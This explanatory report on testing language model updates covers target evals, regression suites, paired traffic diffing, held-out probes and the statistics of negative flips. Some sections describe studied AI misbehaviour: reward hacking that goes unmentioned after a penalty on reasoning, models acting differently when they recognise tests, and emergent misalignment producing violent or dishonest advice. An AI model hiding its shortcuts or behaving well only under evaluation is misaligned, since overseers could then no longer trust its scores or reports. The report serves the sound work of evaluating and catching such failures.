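# Target evals, regression suites, traffic diffing and held-out probes: what each catches and misses when a language model is changed

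## What can go wrong when a model is changed, and four ways to look for it

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Its response to a given message depends largely on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and its system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the developer puts in front of every conversation. Developers change both often. They train a model further to make it better at law or arithmetic, edit the weights to correct a fact, or add a line to the system prompt asking for shorter answers. In this report, an "update" is any of these changes, or a change to settings or to the software around the model. The baseline model is the version in use before the update, and the candidate model is the changed version that the developer is deciding whether to release.

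Checking whether an update had its intended effect is usually manageable, but finding its other effects is much harder because of how language models are built.

### Why an update rarely stays local

In ordinary software, a programmer can usually rewrite the function that calculates sales tax without changing the login page. A language model uses the same weights to write a poem, tax advice and a Python script, so training that makes one kind of answer more likely also changes weights that the other answers depend on. A change to the system prompt can also affect other tasks, including ones its author never had in mind, because the prompt precedes every task. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, adding one line about length to the system prompt lowered the quality of the code that Claude Code, a programming tool, produced in spring 2026.

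OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a verbal tic through several generations of the company's models. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, and the training reward for that personality happened to favour metaphors about goblins and gremlins. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as creature words became more common with that prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. Some of the model's answers that mentioned goblins then went back into the training data, which reinforced the tic.

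The best-known harmful case of an unintended change is "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts behaving badly on unrelated subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a model that, after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, praises dictators and recommends crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. The paper's explanation is that the original model already contains a small set of internal directions, a sort of shared persona, that governs its behaviour on many topics. Blocking those directions during training cut the rate of broad misbehaviour from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had received no bad training produced misbehaviour at rates of up to 45.4%. Together, these results are good evidence that the narrow lesson spreads through something the model's answers share,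 at least for this kind of training data.

Ordinary commercial training can do something similar. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that training the previous version, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in defending itself against hostile agents had inadvertently contributed to dishonesty. Anthropic dropped the training. In a simulated vending-machine business, the new model no longer showed the same misconduct, but as a side effect it fell for scammers more easily and negotiated worse deals. At the highest effort setting, it finished with $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7.

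A developer probably can't reliably foresee such problems by reading the training data, and so has to test the candidate. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) asked machine learning researchers to predict which behaviour a dataset would induce. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Four instruments

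Suppose a developer trains a model to stop inventing citations. Four kinds of test could show what the training changed. They differ in where their inputs come from, what the developer compares the output with, and who chose in advance what to look for.

A target eval tests the one behaviour or skill that the update was meant to change. An eval, short for "evaluation", is an input and a way of scoring the model's response. The people making the update write the inputs or collect them from the complaints that led to it. Here they might use a few hundred requests for sources on obscure subjects. They also choose what to score, which in this case is only whether the cited works exist. They then compare the candidate's score with the baseline's score on the same requests, or with a pass mark.

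A regression suite is a fixed, broad set of tests that the developer reruns on every update to check whether anything that worked has got worse. Its inputs come from public benchmarks, old bug reports and retired target evals. The developer compares the updated model's results with the baseline's on the same items. What the suite tests was decided by everyone who ever added to it, most of whom knew nothing about citations or this update.

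In paired traffic diffing, the developer runs the baseline and candidate models on the same inputs from real users and examines how the responses differ. Each input is usually a prefix, meaning a conversation cut off just after a user message, and each model writes the next reply. There is no answer key, so the developer compares the two replies with each other. Nobody has to decide beforehand which differences matter, but the developer still has to choose which conversations to sample.

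A held-out behavioural probe is a test scenario written to check a particular behaviour. The developer keeps it out of training and doesn't use it to make choices while developing the update. For the citation update, a probe might be a conversation in which a user presses the model to agree to a false claim about a medicine, and references never come up. The developer compares the model's response with a standard set beforehand and with the baseline's response to the same scenario. If a team tries three training recipes and picks the one that does best on the probe, the probe is no longer held out, even though no model was trained on it.

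Target evals, regression suites and fixed collections of held-out probes all depend on someone having thought of the failure first. The general term for any such fixed set of tests is "known-probe suite".

These names are working labels, and organisations use others. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes "capability evals", which start with a low pass rate and give a team something to improve, from "regression evals", which should pass nearly every time. A capability eval can "graduate" into a regression eval once the model reliably passes it. In 2025 OpenAI sorted its checks into offline evaluations, spot checks by experts, safety evaluations and small A/B tests, in which a few live users get the candidate and the company compares signals such as thumbs-up rates. Terms for work on paired responses are still unsettled. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model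 Diffing* (2026) uses "model diffing" for collecting one response from each of two models to every prompt and describing the differences. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe a related method, "deployment simulation", in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They use a candidate model to regenerate the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations, then estimate from the results how often it will misbehave after release.

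### The kinds of failure

The most obvious failure is that the intended change did not happen. The change may also happen only on prompts worded like the test's, which is harder to notice. For example, if every prompt in the citation eval contains the words "please cite your sources", the candidate might give real references when a prompt includes that phrase but still invent them for a user who writes "where did you read that?"

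An update can worsen a known ability outside its target. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model that was further trained on legal data. Its score on a standard test of general knowledge rose by 0.4% and its score for following instructions rose by 0.7%, but its robustness across languages fell by 16.4%. A developer who looked only at the first two scores would have seen nothing wrong. An unwanted change like this, in behaviour that the update was not meant to touch, is called collateral damage.

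A known ability can also get worse for a few cases while the average holds. Say a model answers 1,000 test questions before and after an update, loses 60 that it used to get right and gains 60 others. The accuracy is identical. If $F$ is the share of items that went from right to wrong and $B$ the share that went from wrong to right, then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = B - F,$$

and a difference of zero is compatible with any amount of breakage, provided the gains match it. An item that the baseline got right and the candidate gets wrong is a negative flip. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, count flips in both directions for this reason, arguing that knowing one US president does not make up for forgetting another. Their results are also a useful corrective to alarm. Across almost 30 combinations of model and training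 method, they mostly found low to moderate forgetting, often alongside real gains in mathematics and logic.

A changed model can also fail without losing any ability. A new habit can appear in ordinary use, as the goblins did. OpenAI notes that it didn't discover them through a collapsing eval score; it checked for verbal tics after complaints about the model's overfamiliar tone. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) examines another example, the flattery that an April 2025 update brought to GPT-4o.

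Some new habits appear only in situations that current traffic lacks. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that models trained on a mix with just 5% insecure code can look clean on standard evaluations. The same models misbehaved when asked to format their answers as Python strings, which resembles the context of the insecure examples. If current users never make that request, even a very large sample of their conversations will not reveal the habit. It will stay hidden until a new product or a new group of customers introduces the request.

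A sample can also be too small to catch rare misbehaviour, even when the trigger is present in the traffic. Williams and colleagues treated about 0.003% of conversations, or three in 100,000, as the lowest rate at which they could reliably detect a new kind of misbehaviour. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 conversations has about a 3% chance of containing at least one instance. For a 95% chance, the developer needs roughly 100,000 conversations, and a way to recognise the misbehaviour. At the same rate, a service handling 100 million conversations a day would produce about 3,000 cases daily.

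Finally, a model may behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that this awareness can distort results in either direction. A model may act better than usual because it is under examination, or worse because it has worked out that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. The ability to recognise tests is well documented. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 system card reports that, in testing by the UK's AI Security Institute, the model distinguished real deployment data from synthetic reproductions of the same tasks with 79% accuracy. But a model may not act on this recognition. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with being tested, Opus 4.8's behaviour changed only modestly, which is some reassurance about that model but not about later ones.

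### Graders

A grader is the rule, person or language model that scores a response. A rule written in code might look up each citation in a library catalogue. Such rules are fast and cheap and give the same verdict every time, but they can be too literal. Anthropic describes a benchmark on which its Opus 4.5 model first scored 42%, partly because the grader expected 96.124991… and rejected 96.12. The score rose to 95% after the company fixed the faults in the test and made the software around the model less restrictive. Human experts handle nuance far better, but they are slow and expensive.

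Language models now do much of the grading that code cannot do. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking to label all the misbehaviour in their study, which covered about 1.3 million conversations. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.7 score how well Opus 4.8 followed the document that sets out its intended values, and warned that the scores might inherit the grader's biases. A model that reasons like its grader may score higher than it should.

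Comparing a candidate with a baseline removes part of this problem. If a grader is too harsh on both models, most of the harshness cancels when the developer subtracts one score from the other. Thede and colleagues tried ten grading models and found that the measured changes varied by only about 1.1 percentage points between them. But subtraction doesn't remove a grader's bias toward the candidate's style, which could arise when an update changes style.

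### Confirming a known change and discovering an unknown one

Even a good grader scores only what its instructions cover. For example, a grader that checks only whether citations exist will pass an answer that has four real references but also mentions goblins six times.

Developers use target evals, regression suites and held-out probes to answer the question "Did this known thing change?" Someone must first name the thing, but the developer then gets a number that can be checked against a threshold and compared with the next update's number. Paired traffic diffing is suited to the question "What changed?" It compares the responses of two models and produces a description of how they differ. A developer can also run an ordinary grader over the same responses to answer the first question.

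Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues argue in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) that fixed benchmarks are poorly suited to finding unexpected changes, because they summarise behaviour along dimensions their curators chose in advance. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) makes the same point about safety testing. People write the benchmarks, so the benchmarks cover only risks that people have already thought of.

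Any two large sets of text differ in some way, so discovery will turn up a few patterns that are pure chance. Pope and colleagues therefore write their descriptions from one set of prompts and check them on another, without telling the checker which model wrote which response. Williams and colleagues also separate discovery from measurement. They first audit the replayed conversations for misbehaviour nobody has listed, then write a grader for each new kind worth tracking and freeze it before they measure how often that kind occurs. Later updates can then be tested for the same misbehaviour.

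## Target evals: what they prove, and why they cannot show damage elsewhere

Pope and colleagues note that developers usually judge a change to a model by whether it achieves its objective. This is a sensible place to start, because a test containing only one kind of request is the most efficient way to find out whether the model now handles that kind of request differently.

### What a target eval does well

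To test the update meant to stop a model inventing citations, the team collects 400 requests for sources and keeps them out of the training data. It varies the wording so the updated model can't pass by reacting to a stock phrase. A response passes if every work it cites exists. The old and updated models both answer all 400 requests, and the team compares their results item by item.

Suppose the baseline passes 70% of the requests and the candidate passes 78%. Behind that gain, 12% of the items went from wrong to right ($B$) and 4% went from right to wrong ($F$). The standard error of the gain, roughly how far it would typically move if the team drew a different 400 requests, is

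$$\sqrt{\frac{B+F-(B-F)^2}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.12+0.04-0.08^2}{400}}\approx 0.02.$$

The gain of 8 points is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The team used the same requests for both models. With a separate set for each, it would need about two and a half times as many requests per model to get the same precision.

A broader test would probably miss this improvement. In a suite of 5,000 items with 20 citation requests, a gain of 8 points on those 20 raises the overall score by 0.03 points. Replaying random traffic is also inefficient. If 2% of conversations involve a request for sources, the team has to replay 20,000 conversations to get 400 relevant ones.

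A good result on the target eval is therefore evidence only that the candidate does better, by the grader's standard, on requests like those in the eval. Without that evidence, there is little reason to release the update. But the evidence is useful only if the grader's standard is a good stand-in for the behaviour the team wanted.

### When the score improves and the behaviour does not

If the citation grader only checks for works that don't exist, it would give full marks to a candidate that never cites anything. The team can fix this by also requiring the response to supply the sources the user asked for. Other gaps between score and behaviour are harder to spot, especially when training directly targets what the score measures.

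*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the reasoning that the model writes before its answer. Reward hacking means getting the reward for a task without doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected results. Open discussion of reward hacking fell by 61%, but the share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

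Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more of the evidence from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61% refers to how often hacking-related terms appeared. Over the same training, solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. If the shortcuts themselves also increased by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. In that case, a team whose target eval counted admissions of cheating would have reported a large success while cheating increased.

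Google also examined a comparable run with the model's thoughts hidden, and there the talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the silence. The run was small and wasn't used for any production model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other training. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by thezvi, quotes Google's stated policy of avoiding training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning.

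The team can fix the eval by grading the solution itself, perhaps by running the submitted program on inputs the model has never seen. The score then better reflects the behaviour the team cares about, but only on the tasks in the eval.

### Why the score does not constrain anything else

Assume now that the grader is perfect. Let $T$ be the set of target inputs, $M(x)$ the response of model $M$ to input $x$, and $s$ the grader's mark, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The score is

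$$S(M)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T}s\big(x,M(x)\big).$$

The formula includes only inputs in $T$, so two models that respond identically to those inputs get the same score, even if they respond differently to every other input. For example, a programmer could easily put a filter in front of the citation candidate that passes on requests for sources and returns gibberish for all others, and the candidate would still score 78%. Raising the number of items from 400 to 40,000 would cut the standard error from 2 points to 0.2, but it wouldn't expose the filter, because the score would still estimate the same quantity.

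Even within $T$, $s$ records only one attribute of each response, so a candidate may still pass if its references are real but don't support its claim, or are buried in three pages of padding. Pope and colleagues make a similar complaint about behavioural tests that reduce a response to one word, such as "yes" or "no". Two models can give the same word but differ in how they hedge, justify or elaborate.

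Real updates don't install gibberish filters, and because the same weights serve every task, a better score on one task can be some evidence about the others. But a gain on one task can accompany either gains or losses elsewhere. The legal training that Thede and colleagues studied slightly raised scores for general knowledge and following instructions, while robustness across languages fell sharply. Kassem, Farnadi and colleagues point out in *REVIVING YOUR MNEME* that removing knowledge of biology from a model can make it worse at chemistry. To learn how a particular update affected another behaviour, someone has to test that behaviour, and the evidence then comes from that test rather than the target eval.

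The damage can easily outweigh the gain, because the target is usually a small part of what people use the model for. If $w$ is the target's share of use, $\Delta_T$ the change in success rate on the target and $\Delta_R$ the average change on the rest, the change overall is

$$\Delta=w\,\Delta_T+(1-w)\,\Delta_R.$$

Say that requests for sources make up 2% of use and improve by 30 points, while everything else gets worse by 1 point:

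$$0.02\times 30+0.98\times(-1)=0.60-0.98=-0.38.$$

In 100,000 conversations, 600 more requests for sources go well and 980 more of the other conversations go badly, so the model is 0.38 points worse overall. A loss of about 0.61 points on the other conversations would be enough to cancel the gain, and few individual users would notice a change that small.

Damage elsewhere is also much harder to measure than a gain on the target. If 33% of target items improve and 3% break, the 30-point gain reaches twice its standard error with only 12 items. If 3% of other items improve and 4% break, the 1-point loss needs about 2,800 items to reach the same threshold, and they must be spread across everything else the model does. So a team can be sure after an afternoon's work that an update achieved its target, and still not know that it did more harm than good.

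This sum treats every conversation as equally important, which may be wrong. A lawyer who files an invented precedent suffers more than someone who gets a slightly clumsy email, so a developer could reasonably accept the trade. But the average drop of 1 point may hide a complete failure in one small area, such as a language that accounts for 1% of use. A developer has to measure these effects before weighing them.

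### Emergent misalignment: a narrow target with broad effects

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) was the first paper to describe bad behaviour spreading from insecure code to unrelated subjects. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on exchanges in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with an undisclosed security hole. On coding requests held back from training, the resulting model wrote vulnerable code more than 80% of the time, so the training had worked by the standard of a target eval.

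The researchers then asked questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the answers included advice to users to electrocute themselves and a suggestion to use violence to make quick money. A language model graded each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment, which roughly meant how well the answer fitted with human interests. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and, to exclude most gibberish, above 50 for coherence.

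By that measure the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions that the team had registered before the experiment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the team chose the eight afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. The 6% rate is therefore the better guide to how the model would answer an arbitrary question of this sort, though it is still alarming for a model whose only new training was on bad code.

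Control experiments helped narrow down the cause. The broad misalignment did not appear after training on secure code, or after training on insecure code that the user's message said was for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. The code in the second case was just as unsafe, so the assistant's implied bad intent seems to have mattered. The journal version, published in *Nature* in January 2026, reported misaligned answers in as many as half of cases with more capable models.

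Domingues and colleagues have since run a larger controlled comparison, with eight open-weight models and 13 training datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control copy of each model on the same prompts, but with good answers instead of bad ones. The controls showed almost no increase in misalignment. Because they also had the same training settings and test questions, this is strong evidence that the content of the bad answers drives the effect.

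Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then tested 12 open models of up to 671 billion parameters. They trained separate versions of each model on secure and insecure code, using two random seeds, which fix the random choices in a training run. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned with both seeds when trained on insecure code rather than secure code. Three others did so with only one seed, so a developer could train one of them twice in the same way and see the effect only once. Domingues and colleagues used a single seed throughout, so their study cannot show how often the result depends on the seed.

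Schreiber and Goldstein asked models to finish a sentence about what they would do if someone betrayed their trust. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, wrote "end the friendship" when trained on secure code, but "track them down and confront them with a gun" when trained on insecure code.

Schreiber and Goldstein tested copies of the models saved during training and found that, on average, the models had acquired 93% of the intended coding skill before any significant misalignment appeared. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93.3% of the skill by step 8 of 40 and showed almost no misalignment, but it became sharply more misaligned while it gained the last few points of skill. A team that watched only the target eval would have seen the score level off near its maximum.

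Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that developers can usually avoid the problem by stopping early, but the last safe step ranged from 8 to 36 across their runs. For Qwen3-235B, it was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. They found it by running a separate misalignment test on each saved copy, and the target score alone would not have been enough to locate it.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe a more gradual process in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. In most of their runs, misalignment grew steadily as the model got better at predicting the training answers (that is, as its training loss fell). None of the schedules they tried for how fast the model learns gave meaningfully better behaviour for the same loss. The two accounts may be compatible, because Schreiber and Goldstein date the onset from the first statistically significant difference, and a slow rise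 takes a while to become significant.

Zhang and colleagues took chemistry questions from Stack Overflow, a site where users vote on each other's answers, and trained models on either the best-rated or the worst-rated replies. Even the best-rated replies caused some broad misalignment, although the worst-rated caused more. Domingues and colleagues, by contrast, found almost none after training on good answers. Differences in the data could explain this, since even a popular answer on a website may be curt or careless in ways that a purpose-written good answer is not.

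A developer can't apply the rate from one of these experiments to a different dataset, but the basic effect has held up in several attempts to reproduce it. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Most of the apparent recovery that earlier work had suggested would quickly follow a little good training disappeared when Rao and colleagues controlled for response length. Researchers still disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread at all.

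Adding a single "misalignment rate" next to the target score would not be enough either, because the rate is an average, and quite different faults can produce the same average. Domingues and colleagues scored eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Models with nearly the same rate on the original eight questions had quite different profiles across these behaviours.

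### Checking the neighbours of an edited fact

Researchers who edit single facts in a model had to deal with collateral damage early on. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which makes a small, calculated change to the weights of one layer so that the model gives a new answer about one subject. A typical edit makes the model answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome.

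If a model has been edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the simplest target eval prompts it with "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" and checks for "Rome". A model that had only memorised the sentence would pass, and so would one that now put every landmark in Rome. Meng and colleagues therefore added two checks. Paraphrase prompts test the edited fact in different words. Neighbourhood prompts test other subjects that shared the original answer, such as the Louvre, which the model should still place in Paris.

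These checks revealed differences between methods that testing only the edited sentence missed. On GPT-2 XL, a small model by today's standards, both ROME and ordinary further training scored 100% on the edited sentence. The unedited model had preferred the correct answer on about 78% of neighbourhood prompts. That fell to about 75% after ROME and about 40% after ordinary training.

The same idea applies to the citation update. Paraphrases of the requests show whether the fix depends on certain words, and neighbouring requests, perhaps for quotations or dates, show whether it has disturbed the model's behaviour on similar tasks. Both checks take little work to add and are worth including.

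Neighbourhood checks still depend on someone's idea of what counts as a neighbour. Meng and colleagues sensibly chose subjects that shared a property with the edited one, but a network's weights need not be organised around shared properties. In *Detecting Edit Failures in Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues (2023) put the edited fact in front of the neighbourhood prompt, and edited models then got the neighbouring facts wrong much more often. The damage was already there, but the original prompts didn't trigger it. A check on neighbours also won't catch a change of tone or persona. Pope and colleagues compared responses without deciding in advance which kinds of difference to look for, and found unexpected changes after both edits and unlearning (training a model to lose selected knowledge).

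### Can the training run give a warning?

Since nobody can list every neighbour, it would help to have a general alarm, some number that rises whenever an update has disturbed a model more than it should. The obvious candidate is the statistical distance between the old outputs and the new ones. Researchers usually measure it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{old}}\,\|\,p_{\text{new}})=\sum_y p_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}.$$

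Here $p(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model gives response $y$ to input $x$. The divergence is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as the candidate gives less probability to responses that were likely under the baseline. If the baseline answers "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time, and the candidate gives each answer 50% of the time, the divergence is about 0.37 with natural logarithms.

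*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld et al., 2025) argues that a model's divergence from the original, measured on inputs from the new task, predicts forgetting well. The paper compares supervised training, in which a model imitates given answers, with reinforcement learning, in which it earns rewards for its own answers. At the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning erased less of what the model could do before, and the divergence accounted for much of the difference. If this holds generally, a team with a target eval already has the inputs it needs to estimate forgetting.

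Shenfeld and colleagues' finding is consistent with the argument that behaviour on the target inputs doesn't constrain behaviour elsewhere, because that argument is about guarantees. They report a regularity in how certain kinds of training change a model, and a regularity can be useful and still fail for some other update. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) notes that Shenfeld and colleagues found the divergence a strong and consistent predictor, while Chen and colleagues (2025) found its value limited and inconsistent.

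Both groups studied average forgetting in controlled training experiments. Sheng and Lu instead studied real releases, comparing five pairs of successive versions of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on six benchmarks. They tried to predict which individual items would become negative flips. Their baseline predictor was the new model's confidence in its own answer, and they tested whether each measure of distance between the versions improved on it.

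Confidence alone did best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and code, signals based on divergence or on shifts in likelihood most often added information beyond confidence. No signal was best for every update, and combining several rarely beat the best single one. The code results rest on little data because one of the two coding benchmarks had only 10 to 17 negative flips per pair of models. Still, the overall results suggest that the disagreement between Shenfeld's group and Chen's may come partly from the choice of tasks and updates.

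Sheng and Lu also measured distance on the questions where the flips might occur, which is different from measuring it on the target inputs and hoping the result applies to other questions. Their method lets a developer send risky questions back to the old model, provided that both models are still running and their internal probabilities are available. It can't identify a risk on a kind of question that nobody has run.

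A large divergence is a good reason to test more widely before release, but it doesn't prove damage. An update meant to make every answer shorter will change the outputs a lot even if it works perfectly. A small average divergence offers little reassurance. A candidate that matches its baseline in 99,997 of 100,000 conversations and gives dangerous advice in the other three will usually look almost identical to it.

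## Broad regression suites: how they detect lost abilities and when they are too blunt

No signal from a training run can replace testing, so a developer who wants to know what else an update changed has to test the candidate model on other tasks. A regression suite makes this testing routine. Programmers have long rerun old tests after every change to ordinary software, and language model developers have adopted the practice.

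### How a suite blocks a release

Anthropic suggests starting a suite with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures, which a team can find in its bug tracker and in the manual checks it already makes before a release. A mature suite may have thousands of items. The team freezes the items, graders and settings, runs the baseline and the candidate on every item, and compares the results. If the candidate's losses exceed a preset threshold, the team holds the release until someone has investigated them.

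Anthropic's training material for developers describes a regression suite for a coding agent, a model that edits and runs software by itself. The suite runs on a schedule and whenever someone changes the agent's written instructions. If a change lowers the pass rate, a colleague reviews the change before it takes effect. After each incident in production, the responsible team adds a permanent test for it to the suite.

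A team can check that its threshold works by damaging the system on purpose. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) describes such a test on two sets of support tickets. One bad prompt lowered the policy-check pass rate by more than 90 points on both sets. A subtler one lowered it by 8 points on one set and 2 on the other. The harness blocked the release in all four cases.

### Comparing items instead of averages

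Suppose we test the citation update on a suite of 2,000 items. The baseline gets 1,600 right and the candidate gets 1,620, so accuracy rises from 80% to 81%. The candidate gets 100 items right that the baseline got wrong, but it also gets 80 items wrong that the baseline got right (negative flips).

The negative flip rate is 5% if the team divides the 80 losses by the 1,600 items that the baseline got right, as Sheng and Lu do. It is 4% if the team divides by all 2,000 items, as Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) do in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*. Dividing by 1,600 is more natural because it measures how likely something that worked is to break. Rates from different papers are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

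Comparing item by item also gives a more precise estimate of the average change. With the formula used earlier for the citation eval, the standard error of the 1-point gain is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05+0.04-0.01^2}{2000}}\approx 0.0067,$$

or 0.67 points. A team that kept only the two averages would have to treat them as results from separate sets of questions, which gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80\times 0.20+0.81\times 0.19}{2000}}\approx 0.0125,$$

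or 1.25 points. The paired figure is smaller because both models tend to fail the same hard questions and pass the same easy ones.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend a test that the statistician McNemar published in 1947. It ignores the 1,820 items on which the two models had the same result. If the update made no overall difference, each of the other 180 items was as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. The test measures how lopsided the tosses were:

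$$z=\frac{100-80}{\sqrt{100+80}}\approx 1.5.$$

Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 14% of the time, so the team has only weak evidence that the candidate is better.

It can't conclude that the models are equally good either, because the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 2.3. If the team decided beforehand to accept an average loss of up to 1 point, the candidate passes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recommends setting such limits in advance, which stops a team from choosing its tolerance after seeing the result.

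Now suppose that 100 of the 2,000 items are in Portuguese, and that they account for 40 of the 80 losses but only 4 of the 100 gains. If the baseline got 80 of these right, the candidate gets 44, a drop of 36 points. On the other 1,900 items it improves by about 3 points, so the overall average still rises by 1 point. A team that looked only at the average would release a model that now fails more than half of the Portuguese items.

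McNemar's test on the Portuguese items alone gives a z of about 5.4 in the direction of damage, so the results already contained the evidence. The team can run that test only if it has labelled its items by language. Without labels, someone could still read the 80 lost items in an hour or two, which is probably the most useful way to spend that time on a regression suite. They would soon notice that half of the items are in Portuguese.

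### How common negative flips are

Xie and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model with 110 million parameters, for several classification tasks, then repeated the training with a different random seed. On the four tasks they highlight, average accuracy changed by less than a point, but between 2.3% and 4.2% of all items went from right to wrong. Moving to a larger BERT raised accuracy on a duplicate-question test by 0.35 points, but 2.8% of items went from right to wrong. Taking a majority vote among five models reduced the average rate of these new errors after a change of seed from 4.3% to 1.9%, so random variation between training runs probably caused many of them.

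Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) later found the same thing in larger models. In *MUSCLE*, they trained successive versions of open models for the same tasks. Moving from Llama 1 to Llama 2 raised accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding, by only 0.17 points, while 10.3% of items went from right to wrong. Moving from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 raised accuracy by 8.3 points, and only 3.1% of items went from right to wrong. In their results, smaller gains generally came with more of these losses, so it is worth checking individual items even when the average barely changes.

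Echterhoff and colleagues reduced the Llama flips by about 40% with extra training that pulled the new model toward the old one's outputs wherever the new one got a word wrong. They also argue for counting items on which the model replaces one wrong answer with another. Users learn to work around familiar mistakes, so a new mistake can disrupt their work even when the score is unchanged.

For open-ended writing, the flip rate depends heavily on the grader. *FlipGuard* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied preference training, in which a model learns from judgments about which of two replies is better. In one experiment, a reward model (a network trained to score replies) rated 56% of the new replies worse than the old ones. The share was 40% when GPT-4 Turbo was the grader and 24% when Llama 3 70B was. A team that changes graders between updates could easily mistake such a difference for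 a change in the model.

If developers could predict which items would flip, they could test only those, but none of the signals that Sheng and Lu tried worked for every update. One signal, low confidence in the old model's answer, predicted flips fairly well on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. For the five pairs of versions described earlier, the old model was less confident on a random flipped item than on a random surviving one 74% to 84% of the time. On the coding benchmark HumanEval, the figure was only 44% to 64%, where 50% is guessing. For a sixth pair, the bigger jump from Llama 2 to Llama 3, it was 30% on MMLU-Pro, which means the old model tended to be more confident on the items that flipped.

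Predicting negative flips is even harder in live use, because nobody knows which of the old model's answers were right. On MMLU-Pro, the new model's confidence identified flips well among items the old model had answered correctly, scoring 0.82 to 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. When Sheng and Lu included the other items, the score fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model, but this produced a clear net gain, of 1.8 points, in only one of the three cases they discuss. For now, a developer who wants to find negative flips has to run the whole suite.

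### Two runs of the same model

Some flips happen by chance rather than because of the update. Language models usually choose each fragment of text partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. A model that answers a question correctly 70% of the time has a 21% chance of getting it right on one run and wrong on the next, even with no update in between.

Scores can change between runs even at temperature zero, because small rounding errors vary with the hardware and with the other requests the server is handling. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B twice on 25,282 items with the same command, and 1.3% of the scores changed. When they changed the hardware or serving software, 2.4% to 2.8% changed. A few negative flips are therefore normal even when the model is identical.

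The problem is worse for agents, because an early difference can send them toward another solution. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several agents ten times each on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software faults to repair. The best and worst runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Hardware can affect scores as much. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), the same Claude model scored 6 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, with unlimited memory and processing power than with strict limits. A team should therefore rerun the baseline alongside the candidate, on the same machines, rather than compare the candidate with an old score.

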